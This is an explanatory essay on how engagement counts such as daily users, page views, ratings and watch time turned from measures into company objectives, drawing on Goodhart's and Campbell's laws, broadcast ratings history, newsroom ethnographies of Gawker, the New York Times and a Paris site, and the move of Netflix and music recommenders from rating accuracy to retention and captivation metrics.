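# How engagement metrics became company objectives and what that predicts for AI labs

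## Engagement metrics and how a measure becomes a target

An engagement metric is a count of what people do with a product, such as visits, clicks, replies or minutes of use, that a company takes as a sign of the product's value. Broadcasters counted listeners and viewers long before the internet. News sites count readers per article, social networks count the people who open the app each day, and AI labs, the companies that build large AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT, count how many users come back. These counts stand in for things the organisations want to know but that are harder to observe, such as whether the audience is better informed, whether the answer helped, or whether the customer will still be glad of the product next year. A count becomes a proxy objective when a company pursues it instead of the goal it stands for.

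### The metrics

Daily, weekly and monthly active users (DAU, WAU and MAU) are the accounts or devices that use a product at least once in a day, a week or a month. The company decides what counts as use. In the filing for its 2012 share offering, quoted in MarTech's *Facebook's $5 Billion IPO, By The Numbers*, Facebook counted any registered member who had logged in and visited within the last 30 days, or who had shared something with Facebook friends through another website. A person who liked a blog post was therefore an active user even without visiting Facebook that month, as Writers Write's *Facebook Includes Users Who Don't Visit Facebook in Active Users Figure* (2012) pointed out. The audience-measurement firm Nielsen put Facebook's American visitors in December 2011 at 153 million, while Facebook counted 161 million active members, according to The Daily Dot. Both figures could be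 right, because the two firms were counting slightly different things.

Dividing daily by monthly users gives the DAU/MAU ratio, a rough measure of habit. At 50%, the average monthly user uses the product every other day. The technology investor Andrew Chen, in *DAU/MAU is an important metric to measure engagement*, gives the usual benchmarks: above 20% is good, and 50% or more is world class. He credits Facebook with making the ratio popular, and thinks people now apply it to products it doesn't suit. It works for messaging apps, but it makes businesses with less frequent use look weak. Most travellers need Airbnb or Booking only a few times a year, and Uber, where Chen used to work, made its best profits on occasional trips such as airport rides.

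Time spent measures minutes of use, per person or in total. It is usually called dwell time for a web page or session, and watch time for video. A reader may spend ten minutes on a page because the article is good or because the answer is hard to find, and the server log looks the same in both cases.

The return rate, or retention, is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as the seven days after their first visit. It is easily confused with frequency, which is how often people use a product. Chen discusses a chart from the analytics firm Flurry in which people played social games often but quit once the content ran out, while they opened weather apps rarely but kept them longer than almost any other kind of app.

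A north-star metric is the one number that a company tells all its teams to raise. In an A/B test, a company gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares their behaviour. A guardrail metric is a measure that must not get worse while a team raises another.

### A small invented case

People use a recipe app to find something to cook. Suppose one has 100 monthly users. On an average day 20 of them open it, so the DAU/MAU ratio is 20% and the average user opens the app on six days of a thirty-day month.

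The team tries moving the search box below an endless feed of food photographs. In an A/B test, 50 users keep the old version and 50 get the new one. In the old group 10 people open the app on an average day. In the new group 15 do, which is a ratio of 30%, partly because the pictures are pleasant and partly because people who failed to find dinner come back and try again. At the end of the month the team asks everyone whether they usually found a dish. With the old version 35 of the 50 say yes, with the new one 27. (Real tests need far larger groups, because luck alone could produce gaps like these among 50 people.)

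If daily users are the north-star metric and nobody runs the survey, the new version looks like a success and the team ships it. The team would stop the launch after the same test if the share of people who found a dish were a guardrail metric. Whether the team ships depends on whether anyone measured what got worse, and surveys are slow and expensive, while the logs already include visit counts.

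The ratio can also rise when nobody visits more often. Suppose 20 users who each came once a month quit the app. Average daily users fall only from 20 to a little over 19, but monthly users fall from 100 to 80, so the ratio rises to 24%. Chen has also seen the reverse, where emails and notifications bring in casual users, so MAU grows faster than DAU and the ratio falls.

### Recorded, reported, targeted, automated

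A company can hold a number at four different stages, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one stage as evidence of another.

At the first stage the company merely records the number. Somebody can look it up, and nothing much depends on it.

At the second stage, the company reports the metric to outsiders such as investors, advertisers or the press. Meta (2026), Facebook's parent company, reported an average of 3.58 billion daily active people across its apps for December 2025. It tells investors that it estimates this figure from internal data on account activity. Once investors expect a published number to grow every quarter, executives have a reason to ask their teams for that growth, though publishing the number does not in itself make it a goal.

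In the third stage, managers make the number a target. They set a level to reach by a certain date, or tie bonuses to the number. People then have a reason to move the number by any means they can, but a person still reviews each change and can reject it.

At the fourth stage, the company automates the optimisation of the number. Software chooses what each user sees by its predicted effect on the number, or a training process adjusts a model until the number rises. If burying the recipe app's search box brings people back, the software will tend to bury it, without anyone having to decide that this is a good idea. This is why *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) treats the long-standing problem with metrics as more serious for AI, whose methods consist largely of increasing a chosen number.

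Companies do not always go through the stages in order. A company can train a recommendation system on clicks for years without ever publishing a click count.

### What changes when people use a number to decide

Before a company can pursue a number, someone has to make different things comparable. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, the sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998) call this commensuration and define it as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". Although a minute spent reading a message from one's sister is a different experience from a minute spent quarrelling with a stranger, a time-spent metric counts them equally. A manager can then add up the minutes, compare them across countries and run an A/B test on the total. This is useful because a company with a billion users cannot interview them all, but it removes the difference between the two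 minutes before anyone has discussed whether it matters. Espeland and Stevens therefore treat commensuration as a form of power as well as a technique, and they examine what is at stake when people insist that something cannot be measured on a common scale.

Reactivity is a change in people's behaviour caused by being measured. The case sociologists know best is the ranking of American law schools. Surrogation, which researchers have studied in experiments with managers, is the related mistake of treating the measure as the goal. People can react to a measure without making this mistake. A cook who writes for the recipe app may know that a photograph of melted cheese doesn't make a recipe better, and post it anyway because the feed promotes it.

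Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, put this kind of response into a simple model. A statistician fits a prediction formula to honest past data and publishes it. Later applicants, for a loan perhaps, can then inflate the inputs at some cost. In the simplest version, where the cost grows with the square of the inflation, an applicant inflates an input by *β*/*c*, where *β* is the weight that the formula gives the input and *c* measures how costly it is to fake. This makes the prediction too high by *β*²/*c*, so doubling the weight on an input quadruples the error. The statistician can cancel the error by lowering everyone's score, but applicants keep wasting effort on inflation because anyone who stopped would score worse.

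The best-known law in this field is named after the economist Charles Goodhart and came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the money supply instead. Each country tended to pick whichever measure of money had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes until then. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the British experience after a change of system in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns tended to be in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart offered his law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In an encyclopedia entry that a central-banking blog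 reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls the sentence as a humorous, throwaway line with no deeper analysis behind it.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997, in an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version covers any measure, which makes it much broader than Goodhart's claim about a statistical relationship that stops holding under pressure. Read literally, it is too strong, because some measures keep working tolerably well after they become targets.

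How badly a proxy fails depends on how the gap between it and the goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) defines this discrepancy *ξ* by *G* = *M* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *M* is the metric, and considers only cases where *M* is very high, because an optimiser selects those. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, in which huge values are extremely rare, the damage is slight. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, *M* and *G* are negatively correlated among the top scores. A score can be extreme because the thing is extremely good or because the discrepancy is extremely large, and with a thick tail the second is more likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sorts the results in a similar way. With no Goodhart effect, the metric stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum.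 In the weak case the correlation disappears, and in the strong case pushing the metric further lowers the expected value of the goal.

For the recipe app, visits and dinners may well rise together while the team fixes a bad product. They may diverge only later, when the versions with the most visits are the ones that keep people searching. Years of agreement between a metric and its goal are therefore weak evidence that the two will still agree under harder optimisation.

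The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar conclusion through his work on evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Campbell's law is that the more people rely on a "quantitative social indicator" to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell went further than Goodhart by arguing that this reliance can damage the activity being measured as well as the measure.

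Campbell's examples show both kinds of damage. Where officials judged police by the share of crimes solved, some officers put off recording complaints until they had solved the cases, which distorted only the statistic. But burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to extra burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed, which made the justice system itself work worse. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". He also thought, as many did, that using several imperfect indicators together would help, which is roughly the hope behind guardrail metrics. He noted that at least one earlier writer on performance measures doubted this.

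### What counts as evidence of an objective

A dashboard that includes daily users proves that a company recorded the number, but showing that it was an objective requires further evidence.

The plainest evidence that a metric has become a target is a written goal with a level and a date, although companies set plenty of goals that nobody takes seriously. Bonuses or promotions that depended on the metric are stronger evidence, because they gave employees reason to care about it whatever the mission statement said. Launch decisions are most informative when two measures disagreed, as in the recipe test, and somebody had to choose between them. A single decision may have had other causes, so a consistent series is much better evidence. The most direct evidence is a training signal, the quantity that a learning system adjusts itself to raise, because the system optimizes for it whether or not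 anyone believes in it. The signal's weight still matters, since predicted clicks may be one term among dozens.

Court exhibits are often the most trustworthy documents for this evidence because employees wrote them at the time, for each other, and in many cases never expected outsiders to read them. But lawyers choose which exhibits to present in order to win a case, and one product manager's email is not company policy. Press leaks have the same strengths and weaknesses, except that the leaker chooses what to release, and the public often sees a few pages without the replies.

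Memoirs can help explain people's motives, but they are a poor source of figures. Goodhart, for example, said he meant his 1975 statement of Goodhart's law half as a joke. Nothing in the sentence suggests this, so only he could have told us, and nobody can check. Former executives have more at stake than he did, because they may want to look prescient or settle a score.

Ethnographers spend months watching people work, so they can see how a newsroom responds to traffic figures, which may differ from what its editors say in interviews. But they study few workplaces, usually by permission and often under a promise to disguise names, so other researchers have trouble checking their findings.

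The reliability of a company's own publications depends on what they are about. An engineer's technical paper is good evidence of what a system optimised when the engineer wrote it. A securities filing is good evidence of how a company defined a number, but usually poor evidence of what its teams did to raise it. A company's claims that it met a target and that users benefited as a result deserve more suspicion. A company that grades itself on its own metric is in the same position as the authorities Goodhart described, who often want to show success once they have set a target, and may change their own behaviour or go easy on manipulation they have noticed in order to claim it.

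## Broadcast ratings and newsroom traffic counts

A commercial radio station broadcasts for free and earns money by selling advertisers access to its listeners. It has no ticket sales to count, and neither the station nor the advertisers can see the audience. In the 1930s, companies emerged that estimated the audience's size for them. Their main product is the rating, the percentage of all people or households in an area who have a given channel on. A channel's share is its percentage of only those listening or watching at the time. If 400 of a town's 1,000 households have a television on, and 100 of those are watching the news, the news has a rating of 10% and a share of 25%.

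### Ratings as a currency

*Rating the Audience* (Balnaves, O'Regan and Goldsmith, 2011), a history based largely on interviews with people who built the ratings business, describes ratings as a currency. Broadcasters and advertisers use them to settle whether an audience exists, what a commercial should cost and whether a programme has succeeded. These two groups are also the main customers for ratings, and a ratings firm sells the same study to many clients at once. In a recruitment letter from the 1970s, the Australian firm McNair Anderson told households that its survey would help "those concerned" to give listeners better programmes. Jonathan Levy, an economist at the American communications regulator who wrote the book's preface, finds it amusing that the letter didn't mention advertisers.

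Buyers and sellers needed one agreed audience figure because they set prices by it, usually as a cost per thousand people or households reached. At $5 per thousand households in a city with a million households, a commercial costs $500 if the station's survey gives the programme a 10% rating, but $350 if the advertiser's survey gives it 7%. Each side would have good reason to commission a survey that suited it, and they would have to argue about the audience before every sale. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance to accept an independent firm's figure, even if that figure turns out to be wrong. Balnaves and colleagues call this agreement the ratings convention, and stress how hard it was to get competing media companies and advertisers to accept a single method.

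In 1942, Joseph Creamer was the promotion and research director of the New York broadcaster WOR, which owned an FM station with about 60,000 set owners in its area. He worried that advertisers would assume they were all lovers of classical music, so he commissioned a study from Nielsen. It sorted listeners into four groups by household income, from A ($5,000 or more) to D (under $2,000). Creamer could then tell clients that the station reached "ALL kinds of people in ALL kinds of homes".

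Ratings also changed what broadcasters made. Once the firms could divide television audiences by age, sex and income, sponsors began to offer networks millions of dollars for shows aimed at specific groups, such as women aged 18 to 49. One sponsor turned against *Gunsmoke*, a Western with high ratings, because its viewers were too old and too rural.

### Why the industry kept a flawed number

In 1963 a US congressional committee investigated broadcast ratings, and its hearings suggested that ratings firms needed an illusion of exactness to keep their clients' confidence. The firms reported ratings to a decimal place even when the sampling error was several percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 homes will usually put a programme with a true rating of 20% somewhere between 17.5% and 22.5%, so it is too small to distinguish a rating of 20.1% from one of 20.4%.

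Ratings had problems beyond sampling. Many firms relied on paper diaries in which people recorded what they had listened to or watched. In February 1970 the Australian radio host Bob Rogers, who said he had never met anyone who had completed a ratings survey, asked people with diaries to ring in. Several admitted to a "slap-happy method" of keeping them, and one woman had handed hers to her nine-year-old daughter. In the row that followed, television stations demanded that the four-week survey be abandoned.

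*Ratings and Audience Measurement* (Napoli, 2011) explains that electronic meters solved some of these problems and created others. A people meter sits on the television, and viewers have to remember to log in and out. A portable meter picks up the sound of nearby broadcasts, but participants have to carry it all day. Participants of all ages get tired of taking part. Older people tend to be good with diaries and bad with gadgets, while younger people are the reverse, so changing the method changes the apparent audience.

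Advertisers and stations can still use an inaccurate rating to set prices if its errors affect every station equally. If every rating is a tenth too high, advertisers will offer a little less per thousand people and nobody loses. Errors that affect some stations more than others are much more serious. When the ratings firm Arbitron replaced diaries with portable meters in several large American cities, measured listening to stations for Black and Hispanic audiences often fell sharply. The stations' owners argued that the new samples were too small and included too few households with only mobile phones. Arbitron replied that the meters were more accurate. Napoli points out that the old diaries may have inflated these audiences, in which case the meters were correcting a mistake.

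The two sides settled in April 2010, with a senior member of Congress mediating, and Arbitron agreed to change how it chose its samples. Programmes were at stake as well as advertising income. A free broadcast has no price to show how much people value it, so programme-makers rely on ratings. If a ratings firm undercounts a group of listeners, the programmes made for them may disappear.

That dispute also helps explain why known errors lasted. Any new method creates winners and losers, and the losers have a strong reason to fight it. This is one form of the lock-in that keeps other metrics in place too. And ratings covered more people, places and years than any alternative.

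### From exposure to engagement

Ratings measure exposure, meaning whether somebody had the channel on, but advertisers have always wanted to know more. Around the 1960s, a committee of the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, divided the path from broadcast to purchase into six stages. The advertiser distributes the message through a programme, people are exposed to the programme, and some of them are exposed to the advertisement. They may then notice it, take in its message and decide whether to buy. Ratings cover only the early stages, so advertisers have to guess at the rest.

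The media scholar Eileen Meehan argued, as Napoli recounts, that broadcasters funded by advertising really aim to produce ratings, so they care only about the people who count towards them. On this view, the rating had already become a proxy objective, and whether people enjoyed or understood a programme hardly mattered. Some ratings services tried to measure how much audiences appreciated what they watched, but these measures caught on in only a few countries.

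The growing number of channels weakened exposure as a measure. Balnaves and colleagues report that the big networks' share of viewing fell from 95% to 40% in the United States and elsewhere. Small audiences are hard to measure with a sample. Around 2010, Nielsen's national sample had 12,000 households, out of more than 100 million with a television. A hit with a rating of 20% would be on in about 2,400 of the sampled homes, and chance would rarely move that count by more than 90 either way, or less than 4%. A niche channel with a rating of 0.1% would be on in about 12 homes, and chance could easily make that 6 or 18. Advertisers can't sensibly pay by the thousand for an audience that may be half or one and a half times the stated size.

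*Toward a Model of Audience Evolution* (Napoli, 2008) builds on this to explain how media industries redefine their audiences. New technology changes how people use media and lets companies record behaviour that nobody could measure before. Fragmentation makes the old exposure figures less useful, so the industry becomes more willing to define its audience in other ways. Broadcasters, advertisers and measurement firms then resist and negotiate until they settle on a new definition that sustains the market for audiences. Engagement was the leading candidate, and the Advertising Research Foundation tried to revise its model around it. But when *Rating the Audience* came out in 2011, buyers and sellers still treated exposure as the key to their decisions.

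If Napoli is right, the industry moved towards engagement because the old measure was failing and the new machines happened to record clicks and minutes, not because anyone had shown that engagement was a better sign of value. The new machines were worse than the old panels in some ways. For example, a website's server log covers every visitor instead of a sample, but it usually doesn't show who the visitors are, which advertisers badly wanted to know.

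### Page views, unique visitors and engaged time

News sites began by counting whatever their servers recorded. A hit is one request to a server, so a page with nine pictures can produce ten hits. Journalists, however, have long used "hits" and "clicks" loosely to mean page views. A page view is one viewing of one page, including a reload. According to *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020), page views were among the first metrics to become established in newsrooms and came from online advertising, so journalists associated them with money from the start.

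A reader who clicks through a slideshow of twelve celebrities, each on its own page, produces twelve page views but counts as one unique visitor, because the site stores a small file called a cookie in the reader's browser and recognises it on each page. Counting unique visitors removes the reward for splitting an article into twelve pages. It still rewards a misleading headline, since a visitor who leaves after five seconds counts as much as one who reads to the end. The cookie identifies a browser, so someone who starts reading on a laptop and finishes on a phone may also be counted twice.

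Engaged time was meant to correct a flaw in click counts, which include visitors who leave a page in disgust. Chartbeat, a company founded in 2009 to sell traffic data to newsrooms, estimates it from signs such as mouse movements and key presses, so that a page left open but unattended doesn't count as reading time. Tony Haile, then its chief executive, wrote in *Time* in 2014 that measuring attention instead of clicks would create a web where "quality makes money". That year Upworthy, a site that specialised in uplifting stories, announced its own measure, "attention minutes".

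In *The Traffic Factories*, the media researcher Petre (2015) saw a cycle in this. A metric becomes popular, critics complain that it encourages bad journalism, and they propose another that will reward good journalism. The first metric loses its reputation, though people sometimes keep using it. Petre doesn't think the replacements are worthless, and the slideshow example doesn't suggest they are. But they also put very different stories on a single scale. A report on drone strikes and a recap of *Game of Thrones* look comparable when measured in minutes, just as they did in clicks.

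### What Chartbeat wanted journalists to feel

From August 2013 to January 2014, Petre observed internal meetings, product tests and client training at Chartbeat's offices, and held 22 interviews and long conversations with 16 employees. By then the company's clients included 80% of the most-visited publishers in the United States. Chartbeat gave her access on condition that she keep clients anonymous and let it review quotations and anecdotes, but it had no say over her analysis. Of the 29 quotations and anecdotes she submitted, it left 24 unchanged, removed two and cut a line or phrase from three.

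She found that the company meant its dashboard, the screen where journalists follow their traffic, to affect their feelings as well as inform them. "It's the feeling that the number produces," one employee told her. The company wanted journalists to feel respected, excited and, when the figures were bad, not too discouraged. Its staff played down poor results in training sessions, and its designers discussed how the product could help clients celebrate good results.

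The best example is Chartbeat's dial, which looked like a speedometer and showed how many people were on a client's site at that second. Each client paid for a maximum number of visitors. When more arrived, the dial seemed to break and didn't show how far over the limit the site had gone. This could persuade a client to pay for a higher limit, but it was also fun. One client, whose limit was 2,000, told Chartbeat that when the dial stood at 1,999, her team liked to imagine that the real number was 2,450 or 5,150. (Petre changed the figures to protect the client but kept their proportions.)

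Chartbeat's display left out page views and prominently showed engaged time, how many readers went on to a second page, and how often readers came back. These measures won the trust of journalists who disliked clickbait. Yet many users mostly watched the dial, which resembles the traffic counts Chartbeat opposed. Petre compares the featured measures to vegetables and the dial to candy, and notes that news sites have the same problem with their stories.

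Chartbeat also decided against recommending stories or where to place them on the page. Its staff often told a story about an editor at *The Sun*, a British tabloid, who used a rival product that did. On the day the new Pope was elected, the software recommended putting him at the bottom of the home page and promoting Katy Perry, and the editor overruled it. *What Data Can Do* (Christin 2020) makes the same distinction. Chartbeat encourages journalists to seek traffic, but an article's numbers don't automatically change how it is treated, and an editor weighs them with other things. The anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork among engineers who were building recommendation systems that do respond automatically.

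### The same dashboard at Gawker and The New York Times

Gawker Media, a network of blogs, and *The New York Times* both subscribed to Chartbeat. At Gawker, Petre interviewed 30 people, mostly writers and editors from six of its eight main sites. She also spent five days between February and July 2014 reading two sites' online group chats, attended some staff meetings and collected internal memos. Her evidence on the *Times* is thinner. She interviewed 20 reporters, columnists, editors, bloggers and analysts there between 2011 and 2015, but didn't observe the newsroom.

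Gawker, which had switched its focus from page views to unique visitors in 2010, displayed traffic rankings on wall screens. One, called the Big Board, ranked stories by their current readers, and another ranked writers by the unique visitors they had brought in over the past 30 days. Each site also had a monthly growth target. A site that beat its target by 12%, for example, received a bonus of 12% of its monthly budget, and bonuses were capped at 20%. Good months led to higher targets, which kept the pressure on staff.

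The company also measured individual writers, dividing each writer's pay by the thousands of unique visitors their posts attracted. It expected the result to be $20 or less, so a writer earning $4,000 a month needed at least 200,000 visitors a month. Writers who stayed above $20 for long risked losing their jobs, and those who wanted a raise had to show sustained traffic growth roughly in proportion to the raise.

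Writers responded by repeating subjects that had done well, such as unhinged letters from brides and friendships between animals of different species. Since hits were hard to predict, they also posted as often as they could, which one writer compared to buying more lottery tickets. Long reported pieces suffered because they took time away from posting. Petre relied on staff accounts of this and did not analyse the articles, so her study can't show how much the sites' content changed.

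Pressure for traffic got in the way when Gawker's owner, Nick Denton, wanted writers to talk with readers in the comments and develop stories with them. Management told writers to join the discussion on at least 80% of their posts, and some met the target by typing "great point!" Gawker then introduced a bonus for good participation, but nobody had a clear way to calculate it, and writers doubted that it was fair.

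Not everyone at Gawker was miserable. Many writers valued the freedom to write what they liked, and some left for more traditional publications and came back. High traffic also reassured people who were getting abuse from commenters. Petre warns that these were people who had chosen to work there and stayed.

At the *Times*, most reporters weren't allowed to see the figures. Editors feared that reporters would chase frivolous subjects, misread the data or lose heart when they learned how few people read their work. Some also didn't want reporters using traffic to dispute their decisions. Annual reviews covered how often a reporter had made the front page of the printed paper, but not how a story had done online. Curious reporters looked over the shoulders of web producers, who had access.

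Editors still used the numbers when it suited them. One had assigned three reporters to a World Series baseball game, two for the printed paper and one for a blog. The blogger was unhappy, so the editor, who had already made the decision, asked an analyst for old traffic figures to prove that the blog would reach more people. Traffic had much influence on the decisions themselves only in the online sections, for example on whether an elaborate interactive feature was worth building.

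Having a metric does not by itself make it an objective. Gawker and the *Times* could both see how many people were reading each story, minute by minute. Gawker made traffic an objective by setting targets for it and tying bonuses and jobs to it, while the *Times* tied its rewards to the front page.

Both policies later changed. After an internal report in 2014, the *Times* set up a team of 23 to build its audience and began to open up access to the data. Early in 2015, Denton announced that Gawker would take down a traffic chart and let a small group of senior editors decide bonuses by judging the work. Petre advised readers not to take the announcement at face value, because Denton had promised before to care less about traffic and had not changed the incentives much.

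### Clicks in New York and Paris

The ethnographer Angèle Christin compared web newsrooms in New York and Paris between 2011 and 2015, conducting 101 interviews and more than 500 hours of observation across eight newsrooms. *Metrics at Work* (Christin, 2020) focuses on two of them, which she calls The Notebook, in New York, and LaPlace, in Paris. According to The Society Pages, a sociology site, she spent several weeks observing each office and shadowing its journalists.

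*Counting Clicks* (Christin, 2018) compares two newsrooms, one in New York and one in Paris, that used the same analytics software. In New York, editors based decisions on the traffic numbers, while staff writers were largely unconcerned about them. In Paris, editors had mixed feelings about using the numbers, but writers were fixated on their traffic, even though the French state subsidises the press heavily.

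The difference lay in what writers thought a click meant. New York writers saw traffic as a technical game and a commercial matter, and therefore as their editors' problem. Christin explained in Stanford News' *What this Stanford scholar learned about clickbait will surprise you* (2018) that Paris writers saw it as a sign of their influence on public debate. They worried about market pressure too, but they also took a large readership as evidence that they mattered as public writers. According to a review of the book in the Sydney Review of Books, French editors used the figures as a guide but felt a duty to publish what was important regardless of its traffic.

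The way the two offices were run could also explain the difference, as Stiglich (2021) points out in a review of the book for the London School of Economics, so national tradition isn't the only possible cause. The Notebook had a clear hierarchy and clear rules, so writers could leave traffic to the people responsible for it. At LaPlace, authority was diffuse and journalists had to work out for themselves what counted as doing well, which made traffic numbers an obvious guide. Because the newsrooms differed in both country and organisation, comparing them can't separate the causes. Christin herself listed a site's age, size, finances and management style among the influences, along with its country, in *When it comes to chasing clicks, journalists say one thing* (2014).

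She also warned against taking writers' professed indifference to traffic at face value. Many who told her they didn't care about page views almost always checked whether their articles were among the ten most read. At some sites, writers whose editors pressed them for traffic wrote one clickbait piece in every five to "reset the scale".

LaPlace complicates the lesson of Gawker and the *Times*, because its writers pursued clicks harder than its editors asked them to. Employees can adopt a metric as their own objective even when the company doesn't. In both newsrooms, journalists who lacked standard contracts or worked in sections that colleagues considered less serious had to keep citing their traffic to prove their worth, while those with stable jobs on prestigious desks could dismiss it.

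## Recommendation engineers and the move from predicting ratings to holding attention

A recommendation system is software that picks which films, songs or posts each user sees. It works automatically towards whatever measure of success its engineers choose, whereas an editor can ignore a traffic figure they dislike. In the 2000s the usual measure was how accurately the system predicted users' ratings. Within a few years it had become how long and how often people used the service.

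### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post and asked customers to rate films from one to five stars. Its system, Cinematch, predicted how many stars a customer would give a film. Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make these predictions 10% more accurate. It gave contestants about 100 million ratings from 480,000 customers.

The contest measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE). If *p* is the predicted rating, *r* is the real one and there are *n* ratings, then

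RMSE = √( [(*p*₁ − *r*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *r*₂)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²] / *n* )

Suppose a system predicts 4, 3 and 3 stars for three films, and the customer gives them 5, 3 and 1. The errors are one, zero and two stars. Their squares are 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.67, and the square root of that average, the RMSE, is 1.29. The average error is one star. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives the two-star error extra weight.

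Predicting each film's average rating for every user gave an RMSE of about 1.05, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), and Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the ratings that decided the prize. Netflix offered $1 million to a team that could reach about 0.857, an improvement on Cinematch of less than a tenth of a star.

Teams could upload predictions once a day, as a contestant recalled in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*. Netflix scored them on two sets of withheld ratings. It posted the results for one set on a public leaderboard and awarded the prize based on the other set, whose results it kept secret. A team therefore couldn't win by tuning its system to the leaderboard. In 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with a score of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival team got the same score but submitted about twenty minutes later.

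Netflix never used the winning system, though it did use some of the research. According to *Big & Personal*, an insider's account (Amatriain, 2013), the leading team had combined 107 algorithms after the first year to improve on Cinematch by 8.43%. Netflix took the best two and reworked them to handle 5 billion ratings. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Together the two algorithms had an error (RMSE) of 0.88 stars, so the other 105 reduced the error by only about a hundredth of a star. The final winner blended hundreds of models, and Netflix decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Its chief executive, Reed Hastings, still told Fortune (2009) that the company had got more than its money's worth.

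Amatriain calls the RMSE a "proxy question", which Netflix chose because it was easier to evaluate than the quality of recommendations. Prediction accuracy has a limit, which researchers call the magic barrier, because people rate the same film differently on different days. If someone gives a film four stars in March and three in May, the best possible prediction is 3.5, which is off by half a star both times. The prize threshold was fairly close to this barrier, which may be why the last small improvements took so much effort.

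### From stars to hours watched

By the time Netflix paid the prize, it was becoming a streaming service. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that when the company mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. Streaming let Netflix record what each member watched, when, on what device, and which recommendations they passed over. It now judged changes to its algorithms by whether members kept their subscriptions.

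Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who both worked at Netflix, argue for this choice. All the company's revenue came from monthly fees, and members could easily cancel, so they considered raising revenue by improving the product "fairly equivalent" to raising the value members got from it.

Retention was already high, however, and hard to increase. If half the members in an A/B test stay, Netflix needs about 2 million people in each group to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. So the company also measured hours viewed, since changes that raised hours tended to raise retention too. Hours viewed became a proxy for retention, which was already a proxy for value.

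The second substitution, of viewing hours for retention, was imprecise. One good recommendation can lead to two hours of viewing if it is a film and sixty if it is a long series, so Gomez-Uribe and Hunt concede that counting hours gives series far too much credit. In their tests, more changes raised total viewing with no detectable effect on retention than raised both. The results can't show whether those changes may have improved retention by too little to measure or may have added hours that members didn't much value.

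The first substitution depends on how the company earns its money. An extra hour on an ad-funded service brings in revenue whether or not the user is glad of it, so the argument from subscriptions doesn't apply to a company like YouTube, which also came to rank videos by watch time.

Researchers now judge even the Netflix Prize's own methods by their effect on engagement. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, which uses Netflix viewing data, estimates that going back to matrix factorisation would reduce engagement by 4%, while recommending whatever is popular would reduce it by 12%. Matrix factorisation therefore still provides about two thirds of the engagement gained from personalisation.

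### What music engineers said about hooking people

The anthropologist Nick Seaver watched the same change among people who built music recommenders in the United States. His fieldwork, done between 2011 and 2016, led to his book *Computing Taste*. He told the podcast Reimagining the Internet that companies' lawyers worried about what he might reveal, so he interviewed some of the same engineers repeatedly over several years. He also kept going to research conferences until somebody there invited him to study their company, he told the musicology student Allison Jerzak in an interview. He then spent three months as an intern at a firm he calls Whisper.

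*Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) quotes Mike, the chief scientist of a personalised radio company called Willow (both names are pseudonyms). Mike described his job as making sure the music was awesome. For established listeners, Willow adjusted its choices to how often they skipped songs and how adventurous they were. New listeners had no history, so Willow played them hits. Mike said, "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked."

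At a conference in Dublin in 2012, Seaver attended a workshop on evaluation "beyond RMSE", or root-mean-square error, which compares predicted ratings with real ones. In 2014 he saw Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with a huge, crossed-out "RMSE". Seaver calls the replacements "captivation metrics", which measure how well a system captures and keeps users' attention. They track what people do over time and include daily and monthly active users and dwell time.

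He gives several reasons for the change. Surveys had shown that, beyond a certain point, lowering RMSE no longer made users more satisfied. Researchers were moving into companies, the companies were moving to streaming, and engineers had begun to test small changes weekly or even daily. The change resembles the one Napoli describes in broadcasting, where an old measure was failing just as new machines began to record something else.

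The new metrics also settled a disagreement inside the companies. Developers often told Seaver they wanted to help users, while the business side wanted to capture them. If users who stay are satisfied by definition, both groups can work towards the same number. Mike could say, apparently without irony, that he was both acting in his listeners' interest and trying to get them addicted.

Seaver provides good evidence of how engineers in one industry talked and what they measured, but much weaker evidence of how their systems affected listeners, whom he didn't study.

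### Recommenders as traps

Seaver takes the talk of hooking and capture literally and compares recommenders with animal traps. In 1900 the Smithsonian curator Otis Mason defined a trap as an invention for "inducing animals to commit incarceration, self-arrest, or suicide". By this definition, a trap needs the animal's cooperation. The hunter learns what the animal eats and how it moves, designs the trap around that knowledge and leaves, and the trap works only if the animal behaves as expected. Engineers likewise build a recommender around their assumptions about users, then leave it to run on its own. Seaver argues that the usual dispute over whether users are free or coerced misses most of how this works, because bait doesn't force an animal to do anything but isn't a neutral offer either.

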